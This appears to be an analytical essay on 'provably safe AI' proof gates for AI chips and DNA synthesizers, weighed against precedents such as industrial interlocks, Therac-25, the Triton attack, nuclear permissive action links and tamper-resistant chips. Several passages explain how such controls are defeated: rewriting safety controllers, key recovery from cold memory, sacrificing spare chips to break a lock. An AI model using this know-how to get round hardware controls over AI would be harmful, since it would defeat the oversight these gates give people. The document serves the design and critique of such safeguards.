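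The 2023 paper set a much harder specification, that designs be provably safe for humans. Andrew Dickson, who published a critique of such proposals in August 2024, argued that this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, which was about the most the field could then do. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, made the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimated that meeting the specification would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

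Omohundro answered that the immediate need is much simpler. For a few thousand dollars, anyone can buy a synthesizer that will make whatever sequence its owner types in, and the complete smallpox sequence is public. He would have the machine refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a governing body. The signature might come from a government database of safe sequences or, for new research, from a committee. The proof would show that the machine can't run without a signature.

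This answers the complaint about simulating bodies well, but it abandons the stronger claim, because the proof gate then only checks for a licence. Omohundro's reasons for rejecting human approval of an AI's actions apply to the committee too. A strict committee would also hold up legitimate work. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics.

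### Dickson's challenges and the replies

Dickson's critique raises five challenges. The last is whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof, which is a matter of manufacturing and inspection. The most basic is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

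Omohundro replied that the world's five million or so bridges rarely collapse, because engineers follow precise rules based on physics and on tests of materials. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, an AI that designs a bridge could prove that it had followed them. Another participant objected that these rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could obey all of them and exploit whatever they leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and argued that this is why engineers need better models.

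The objection is stronger than the reply, because the scheme assumes a hostile designer and the record of bridges provides little evidence about hostile designers. Aviation offers a better precedent. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. They used simulations to study the problems that the proof attempt exposed. This was valuable work on a physical system, but the guarantee holds only if aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults.

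Dickson's second challenge is that the most serious threats, such as those involving DNA or misinformation, are too complicated to model. A true photograph, for example, can mislead people when somebody posts it out of context. Omohundro's general answer is to refuse anything nobody can show to be safe, and to start with simpler targets, such as hardware that doesn't leak its keys. Refusing by default is sensible for a DNA synthesizer, but it would make a chatbot refuse nearly everything.

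Even a perfect model needs accurate starting data, which is the third challenge. Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, with errors that people had to correct by hand. Elsewhere in the discussion, Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. Take a weight of mass *m* on a frictionless spring of stiffness *k*. Its energy

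*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes, so its distance *x* from the centre can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), however long it swings. To use this result, one needs only an upper limit on the starting energy. The car is similar, since its gate needs only a lower limit on distance and an upper limit on speed. This answers Dickson wherever such an invariant exists. Nobody has found one for the effect of a new virus on a human body.

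The fourth challenge is that AI will not help enough until it is too late. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but expected little help with modelling the world or gathering data before superintelligence arrived. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge, and reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that, so finding proofs is no longer the obstacle. But the results still support Dickson's distinction, because the Riemann hypothesis and the xv6 operating system came with exact definitions, which wet roads and human cells don't have.

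### Hatfield-Dodds's objections and the lock

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification as one method among several, but the talk argues against three ways people expect it to make AI safe. The most direct is to prove properties of the AI model itself. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle, and a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not hold for the real program. This is a strong objection to verifying large models, but it doesn't affect a gate that checks each action. Teuber and colleagues' result also shows that proofs about small networks are feasible.

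The talk also criticises the plan of combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and would rather people put that effort directly into listing the threats and asking why each would or wouldn't succeed. The wet-road example supports this criticism, but a gate at least makes its assumptions explicit, as a braking figure that engineers can measure.

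Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Such software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. And if developers release AI only as a tool that answers questions, somebody will turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next best action. A gate can still check every command that agent issues. Competitiveness is the harder problem. In the discussion under *Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro wrote that an AI that can't supply a safety proof shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. Another participant replied that this requirement would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive, even after a massive effort to improve verification. A company that followed such a rule could lose business to competitors not bound by it.

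A "provably unpickable mechanical lock", one of the projects on that document's list, would be a small test of the whole approach, with no neural network or living cells involved. Omohundro suggests physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker can learn nothing from the part within reach. The specification is still difficult because somebody has to define picking. One reader asked whether a motorised key that adjusts its own shape would count.

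Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would build it. Omohundro declined to bet. Another defender of the approach, apparently Omohundro's co-author Ben Goldhaber, put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a lock, formally proved that it can't be mechanically picked, and made at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts may study the design beforehand and have until the end of 2027 to open one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail.

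At those odds, the taker breaks even with a one-in-eleven chance of winning. The taker later put the chance below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but did not concede. If nobody tries to build the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet, but that would be better evidence that few people work on such locks than that they are impossible. As of July 2026 neither side had posted an outcome, and the first deadline is 31 December.

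## Safety controllers and interlocks in industry

Many factory machines already have a separate controller that can overrule the main one. If somebody opens the guard around a robot, or the pressure in a reactor passes a set limit, this safety controller stops the machine whatever the main controller commands. Like the Simplex switch, it doesn't depend on how the program it overrules works. Its rules are simpler than that switch's, though, and its fallback is usually just to cut the power.

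### A guard door with two channels

Suppose a robot works behind a fence with a door. The door has two switches, each wired to its own processor in the safety controller. Each processor holds a relay closed, and the motor's current has to pass through both relays. When the door opens, each processor loses the signal from its switch and releases its relay, and the robot stops. If one switch or relay sticks, the other can still stop the robot.

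A stuck switch could go unnoticed for years, leaving the robot with only one working channel. The two processors therefore compare their inputs continually. If the inputs differ for more than a moment, the controller stops the robot and won't restart it until somebody has fixed the fault. The controller also tests itself by interrupting its own signals too briefly to affect the motor and by checking before each restart that both relays have opened.

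A relay needs current to stay closed, so a cut wire or a dead power supply stops the machine just as an open door does. A proof gate that blocks a command when no proof arrives follows the same principle. But stopping isn't always safe. A chemical reactor, for example, may need its cooling pumps to keep running, so engineers have to work out the safe state for each process.

### Integrity levels and who certifies them

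IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning it would not act when needed. For functions needed more than once a year, the limit is a failure rate per hour. For functions needed less often, such as a plant's emergency shutdown, the limit is the probability of failure when the function is needed. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has five performance levels, from *a* (the weakest) to *e*.

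| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure when needed | Nearest ISO 13849 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% | *b* (above 3 × 10⁻⁶) and *c* (below it) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% | *d* |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% | *e* |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% | None |

Level *a* allows 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, too many for any SIL. Most machine safety functions need SIL 2, according to *IEC 61508:2010*, an online guide to the standard, while SIL 4 is for uses such as protecting nuclear reactors.

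These rates cover random hardware failures, such as a relay welding shut. A software bug has no comparable rate, because the program fails every time the same conditions recur. The equipment maker ABB therefore also calls for verifying that the architecture tolerates faults and that the engineers used methods that prevent design mistakes. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at the higher levels, but a controller can be certified without a machine-checked proof.

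Testing companies, such as Germany's TÜV organisations, certify the controllers. A machine builder then combines certified parts and calculates the level of the whole safety function. In the EU, the builder can usually assess the finished machine without an outside body, according to *EU Machinery Regulation* by the testing company DEKRA.

### Safety functions that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six product categories that will need outside assessment. Two of them involve safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour".

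The Regulation does not define that phrase. The certifier Intertek (2025) points out that it could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones whose training ends before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) reads it as covering both. The Regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. This is a safety property, so a gate could enforce it.

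In July 2026 the European Union changed the law so that the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, reports in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that as of August there were no harmonised AI standards under the Machinery Regulation.

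Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, present the objection of Europe's trade unions. They describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why, and argue that workers should not have to wait until 2028 for protection. But the same law postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed under the Act. The unions also worry that the Commission might weaken the requirements while transferring them, which is harder to dismiss because nobody has seen the final text.

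### How much a second channel helps

Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, so λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Technicians test both channels once a year (*T* = 8,760 hours), and a failure stays hidden until the next test. Suppose also that 2% of failures (β = 0.02) have a shared cause, such as an overheated cabinet, and disable both channels at once. A 1997 draft of part of IEC 61508, from the IEC (1997), uses β in this way. Shared failures then occur at a rate of

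βλ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The pair can also fail through two separate faults. One channel or the other fails first at a rate of 2(1 − β)λ. That failure stays hidden for half a year on average, and the chance that the remaining channel fails in that time is about (1 − β)λ*T*/2. Multiplying the two gives

(1 − β)²λ²*T* = 0.84 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The pair fails about 2.8 times in 100 million hours, 35 times less often than a single channel. That rate meets the failure-rate requirement for SIL 3. About 70% of the total comes from the shared 2%. Testing every month instead of every year would only reduce the total to 2.1 in 100 million hours. If the shared portion were 10%, the total would be 10.7, which is too high for SIL 3. Engineers therefore work hard to keep the channels different and physically apart.

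This calculation assumes that failures are accidents, that most of them affect one channel, and that they are no more likely when somebody is standing next to the robot. These assumptions fail against an attacker who knows of a flaw in both channels. The attacker can disable both at once, which makes β equal to 1 for that attack, and can wait until the stop is needed. The average rate λ then does not measure the owner's risk, because the flaw works whenever the attacker uses it. Building the channels differently is worth doing because it forces the attacker to find two flaws, but one input can sometimes defeat both, as the single proof that exploited two Lean checkers showed.

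### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). On earlier models, software mainly made the machine easier to operate, and hardware interlocks helped block dangerous settings. AECL removed many of those interlocks from the Therac-25 and left safety almost entirely to the software, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

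In two accidents at a Texas hospital in 1986, the operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that part of the software missed the change. One patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, when a typical dose was about 200 rads. In the last accident, a one-byte counter rolled over to zero, and the software skipped a safety check.

The older Therac-20 also had the Texas bug, but its hardware interlocks stopped the machine and nobody received an overdose. This is unusually direct evidence for a separate safety layer, because the same bug occurred with and without one.

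*The Therac-25 Incidents*, from Wilfrid Laurier University, reports that AECL's first safety analysis left out the software. After the accidents, AECL corrected the software and added a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single unsafe pulse. Leveson and Turner call the circuit an independent protection against many hardware failures and software errors. A proof could have ruled out both bugs if its description of the software had included the operator's timing and the size of the counter. But Leveson and Turner note that coding errors are a rare cause of computer-related accidents. Most come from mistakes in the requirements, and a proof gate would enforce the requirements even if they were mistaken.

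In the 30-year retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson warns that software now often controls the hardware backups as well. A proof gate would have the same weakness if the AI it guards against could change the gate's software.

### Triton

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malicious software, later named Triton. The controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex model, which more than 15,000 sites use, according to Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems*. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* (2017) calls the Triton attack the first aimed directly at a plant's safety system. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the attack.

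A Triconex controller has three processors that vote, more redundancy than in the robot example. But all three run the same program, so anyone who can replace it can affect all of them. A physical key switch is meant to prevent this, but somebody had left it in the position that allows programming.

The TRITON attack failed because the processors' copies of the program did not pass a consistency check, and the controllers shut the plant down. The comparison and the default to a safe state worked only because the attackers had made a mistake. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *TRITON attack. Comment by Kaspersky Lab ICS CERT expert* (2017) reports no serious harm, but warns that such an attack could cause physical damage. Schneider Electric published a security notice, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and to display an alarm whenever the switch is in programming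 mode.

The controllers had been certified for random faults and for the hazards that engineers had thought of, which did not include an outsider rewriting the program. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that safety functions will have to keep working during a cyberattack. The Regulation leaves the method to standards.

### Workers who bypass guards

Workers defeat safety devices far more often than hackers do. In a study of metalworking firms that Germany's accident insurers published in 2006, 940 respondents, most of them safety specialists, estimated that workers had disabled nearly 37% of the protective devices on machines. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) breaks this down into 14% disabled permanently and 23% temporarily.

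Of the reasons they gave, 43% concerned time, such as working faster, meeting deadlines or producing more. The full report from the insurers' federation, now called DGUV, also describes 202 actual cases that inspectors examined. Guards often slowed the work or blocked the operator's view of it. Bypassing one took 12 minutes on average and usually needed no special tool. Of the machines whose guards were bypassed for automatic running or setting up, 30% to 40% had no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In ten cases the manufacturer had supplied the key, code or other means of bypassing the guard. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors rated it at 4.2.

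DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a similar survey, which 839 people answered between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines, including 10% permanently. This doesn't establish an improvement on 2006, because the new survey covers all industries and its figure for wood and metalworking is nearly 40% of machines. The 37% from 2006 was also not a share of machines, though the insurers' press release that year gave it as one. Both surveys rely on estimates, and the newer one recruited people partly through social media, so those who worry about bypassing may have been more likely to answer.

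The newer survey also supports the idea that inconvenience is the main cause. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%) as the tasks for which workers defeat safeguards. About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 15% said so of light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. Half of respondents knew of a case in which a manager was aware of the bypassing. In companies whose managers tolerated bypassing, 37% of respondents said it had caused an accident, compared with 18% elsewhere.

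European rules have long required guards that nobody can bypass "in a simple way", which one standard defined as by hand or with an everyday object such as a coin or a key. A proof gate that erases its cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it would be much harder to bypass, but some users would still want to. A laboratory whose synthesizer keeps rejecting legitimate orders has the same reason to get around its gate as a machine operator whose guard blocks the view, and it can afford better tools. Fast checks, few mistaken refusals and a safe mode for maintenance would all weaken that motive, but a maintenance mode also gives attackers a way past the gate, as the key switch did in the Triton attack.

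## Locks on nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks inside the weapons. A PAL interrupts the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters normally holds the code, so the troops who guard the weapon or fly the plane can't arm it by themselves. The lock can get in the way of people doing their jobs, and the American military resisted it for years.

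### The 1962 order

Around 1960, an inspection team visiting NATO bases in Germany and Turkey saw planes ready for take-off with live American nuclear bombs on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield planned to shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

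In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest:

1. stop a single deranged person;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
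3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would help with the first and third aims. The fourth required weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tried to bypass the lock, which nobody had developed yet. The programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

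Wiesner also assured Kennedy that the locks need not make the weapons slower to use. Any level of command could hold the combination, and in an emergency the government could release it to the American custodian in the field. Releasing it would make the weapon as ready to use as one without a lock, but would also remove the lock's protection.

### From combination locks to Category F

| Type | Code | Main features |
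|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each hold half of a four-digit code |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews opened it with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Bomber crews could unlock it from the cockpit; later models limited wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |
| Category D | 6 digits | Separate codes for unlocking groups of weapons, training and disabling |
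| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

Limiting the number of tries makes even a short code useful. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and someone entering one every five seconds could try them all in 14 hours. If a six-digit lock allowed only ten tries, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it.

A thief can also bypass the lock without the code. The first PALs were attached to a weapon's wiring, and designers realised that this made them fairly easy to bypass, so they moved later ones deep inside the weapon. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, began working on a design that disables the weapon if anybody interferes with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it worked. A disabled weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

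This design addressed Wiesner's fourth aim. *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) reports that experts believed even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a Category D or F weapon without the code. Outsiders can't test this claim because the details are secret.

The locks also spread slowly. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the programme the highest national priority. Yet in 1974, when two NATO members came close to war, the Secretary of Defense learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PAL. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

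### Strong links and weak links

A PAL stops unauthorized people from using a weapon, and other devices in the weapon protect against fires, crashes and lightning. Plummer and Greenwood, in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In 1961, for example, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating plane moves much like one dropped on purpose, so a sensor that detects falling is not enough to keep it safe.

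Plummer and Greenwood explain that charred wiring behaves unpredictably, and that early designers had no technical basis for assuming a fire would melt the solder and break the circuits. Designers therefore put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that keeps out stray energy. The only gate in the barrier is a "strong link", a rugged mechanical switch that opens only after receiving a particular pattern, often of 24 steps. If each step can take two forms, there are 2^24, or about 17 million, possible patterns. Most strong links lock up after one wrong step, so random electrical noise has almost no chance of opening them.

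Because no barrier survives every fire, designers also include a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the firing energy. Its materials melt at a fairly low temperature, so in a fuel fire it should permanently stop working before the strong link or the barrier fails.

In 1968 the US military required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that proving a single switch reliable to one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons. Engineers instead put two switches, called strong links, in series, each with a failure chance of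 no more than one in a thousand. One responds to a deliberate human command and the other to the motion of a real flight.

Multiplying the two links' chances of failure gives one in a million, but a shared cause can defeat both links at once, as it can both channels of a safety controller. If shared causes accounted for just 1% of each link's failures, they would add a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Designers therefore use different mechanisms for the two links, but Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that designers sometimes lack the space to make the weak links independent too.

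The pattern that opens a strong link is usually not secret. It only has to be unlike anything that occurs by accident, so it offers little protection against a thief who knows it.

### Always and never

Policymakers wanted weapons that would always work when called upon and never detonate otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories' documentary about weapon safety, *Always/Never*, is named after these two demands. The demands conflict. Suppose each of two links in series wrongly opens in one accident in a thousand and wrongly stays shut in one authorised use in a thousand. Together they wrongly open in only one accident in a million, but they block about two authorised uses in a thousand. A PAL adds another way for an authorised use to fail, because the code may not arrive.

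Many officers cared more about "always". When a Sandia engineer briefed the military on the dangers of older weapons, some officials replied that there was already "enough safety", according to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Resistance to PALs was also partly political. Bellovin (2025) writes in *When your security is too secure* that senior generals considered Kennedy inexperienced and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them, although it was mainly about allied countries and bases that an enemy might overrun.

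The forces whose weapons were most exposed to thieves and foreign troops got locks first. The US Navy's weapons at sea had no permissive action links (PALs), because such people were unlikely to reach them and a submarine might not receive the code to unlock them. The Navy relied on procedures that involved much of the crew, and later added a control system to the submarines.

Britain went further and put no PALs on its submarine missiles. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, attributes this to the policy of "last resort". Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders, to be opened only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. If the firing code existed only in London, the attack might destroy it too, so a submarine must sail with everything it needs to launch. Two officers other than the captain have to authenticate a normal firing order. In 2007 the Ministry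 of Defence argued that coded locks were "not relevant" because a launch needs key people from a crew of 150 (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

Those arguments don't explain why the Royal Air Force's bombs lacked PALs. Until 1998, crews could arm them by turning a key like a bicycle lock's, with no code and no second person, according to Jones's BBC investigation, *British nukes were protected by bike locks*. The government's chief scientific adviser had recommended PALs in 1966. Pride seems to have mattered as well as strategy, since the Royal Navy objected that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might disobey orders.

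Even a well-designed permissive action link (PAL) can't prevent unauthorised use once commanders release the code. American B-1 bombers on alert, for example, took off with their weapons' PALs unlocked, and a separate control system stopped the crew from releasing the bombs without authorisation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the danger of unauthorised launch therefore grows after a first limited strike, when restraint matters most.

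### Was the code 00000000?

As an example of weak security, Tegmark and Omohundro write that the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. The story comes from Bruce Blair, who served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, partly as a launch officer for Minuteman missiles. In his column *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), he wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to zeros so that they could not delay a wartime launch, and that the crews' checklist included confirming that no other digits had been dialled in. Robert McNamara, who had pushed for the locks as defence secretary, was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him decades later.

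The Air Force told Congress in a document published in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own manuals. Under the 1973 manual, crews were to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 in normal conditions. Its launch checklist had a crew member turn a switch to "enable", with no step for entering a different code. The 1978 manual added a step for dialling in an unlock code. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the change removed the enabling code from the launch centres and added panels that needed a code sent with the launch order.

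This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point that before 1977 crews already had every code they needed. The Air Force's denial might still be true in a narrow sense, if the equipment stored the real code and the zeros were only the resting position of the switches. Even then, the crew could have enabled the missiles without receiving anything from outside, so security would have been no different.

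The "15 years" figure is less certain. It matches the time from the first Minuteman deployment in 1962 to the new panels in 1977. But in August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put locks on Minuteman, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Crews may well have gone 15 years without needing an outside code, but Blair's documents don't show that the dials were set to zero for that long.

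The zeros were also not a PAL code. Bellovin (2004), in *Re*, a reply to Blair's column, explains that a PAL is part of the weapon, while the Minuteman panel belonged to a "use control system", which governs the launcher. A thief who took the warhead off its missile would take a PAL with it but leave the panel behind. Even with the code set to zeros, the crew was still supposed to wait for an authenticated order to fire, and two people had to turn separate keys.

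A formal proof that the missile launches only if the dials match the stored code would not have exposed the problem, because the theorem would still have been true with a code of eight zeros that everybody knew. The specification also needed to include the condition that the crew does not know the code, which is a fact about people and paperwork. Blair had been warning about terrorists, but the official history links the new panels to a plan that let one crew member sleep on duty, which Blair says would save money on crews.

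### What carries over to AI chips

A proof gate belongs inside the same protective barrier as the circuits it controls, much as a PAL sits inside the weapon. If the gate were on a separate board, the owner could unplug it, and it would have the same weakness as the Minuteman panel. PAL designers also stopped trying to build an indestructible lock and instead made tampering ruin the weapon. A chip that erases its keys when opened works on the same principle.

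A PAL only compares digits, which is much simpler than checking a proof. People decide elsewhere whether using the weapon is right. A chip that accepts only programs with a regulator's signature does a similar job. A chip that checks safety proofs also needs a sound checker and a specification that means what its writers intended.

The physical settings differ even more. There are thousands of nuclear weapons, and soldiers guard them. Their makers can build parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers, as Sandia Lab News (2013) reported when a factory completed its 1,000th strong link for one type of warhead. There are millions of AI chips, and they sit in buildings owned by the people the lock is meant to restrict. An owner can work on a chip in private for years and practise on spares. If each attempt to defeat the lock has a 1% chance of success and otherwise ruins the chip,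 an attacker with 300 chips has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The value of a successful attack depends on the chip's design. One working bomb is enough for a catastrophe, but training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so an attacker would gain little from a method that uses up hundreds of chips for each one it unlocks. An attack that revealed a key shared by every chip would be very valuable.

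The design of locks on AI chips would also be harder to keep secret. The United States classifies the details of its PALs, although it has offered design information to other nuclear powers and approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971. Rival countries that agreed to use such locks on AI chips would each want to inspect the design for hidden controls, so the locks would have to withstand attackers who know exactly how they work.

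The arrangement with NATO allies is the closest precedent, because the United States kept the codes for weapons that other countries' forces might have used without permission. But American custodians stayed with those weapons, and no one would supervise a chip's owner that way unless an agreement required it.

The requirement to always work when authorized is less strict for most AI chips than for nuclear weapons, because a chip that wrongly refuses to run usually costs money but doesn't leave a country undefended. The cost could still be large. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a tamper sensor that gave one false alarm per chip every hundred years would disable about 1,000 chips a year, and the owner would press the manufacturer to make the sensor less sensitive.

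## Tamper-resistant chips and how they have been broken

Banks, phone makers and television companies have spent decades building chips that keep secrets from whoever holds the chip. A proof gate needs the same protection, because an owner who can copy its keys or make it skip its check can bypass even a sound proof checker.

*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of protection. A tamper-resistant device relies on being hard to get into. A tamper-responding device detects a break-in and acts, usually by erasing its keys (zeroisation). A tamper-evident device has a seal or coating that shows afterwards that somebody broke in, so it is useful only if somebody inspects it. In everyday use, "tamper-resistant" covers all three.

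### How a device detects an intruder

In the early 2000s, many banks protected cash-machine PINs with the IBM 4758, a hardware security module (a small sealed computer that stores keys and computes with them). The textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson, 2020) describes its layers. Metal shielding around the processor and key memory blocks stray radio signals. A plastic sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounds the shielding. The sheet is set in a material so similar to it that somebody cutting into the module would struggle to find the conductors. If a conductor breaks, the module erases its keys.

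A battery keeps the sensors working when the module is unplugged. Engineers had to open early modules to change the battery, so a dishonest engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. IBM avoided this in the 4758 by putting the batteries outside the sealed part.

The keys are stored in memory that needs power to hold its contents, so cutting the power should erase them. But memory can keep its contents for a while without power, especially when it is cold, and a key stored in one place for years can leave a lasting imprint. In one old module, about 90% of the relevant bits came back when the power returned. Good modules therefore also have temperature and radiation sensors. Voltage sensors detect an abnormal power supply, which can make a processor malfunction.

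Bank cards, phones and login keys use a secure element, which fits similar protection into a single chip. Its sensor mesh is in the top layer of metal. Most of these chips have no battery, so the mesh does nothing while the power is off.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery, because the device calculates its key from tiny manufacturing irregularities instead of storing it. In 2000 Oliver and Fritz Kömmerling proposed mixing metal fibres into a chip's packaging and deriving the key from measurements of the package, so that drilling through it would destroy the key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that deriving the key might take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. The chip also has to load the key into ordinary circuits to use it, and an attacker may be able to read it there. Anderson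 adds that factories try to eliminate the irregularities that a PUF depends on, so a change in the manufacturing process can suddenly make a design insecure.

### What a certificate covers

The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) sets out the physical requirements.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
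| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and a covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when somebody tampers with a cover or door; protection against abnormal operating conditions, or tests under them |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

The gap between levels 3 and 4 is wide because IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the original standard adopted only the lowest three and the highest. Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a level 3 device.

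NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, but states that conformance is "not sufficient" to ensure that a module is secure. It added requirements on side channels, unintended physical signals such as power use or timing that reveal secrets. Certificates under the previous version of the standard moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*.

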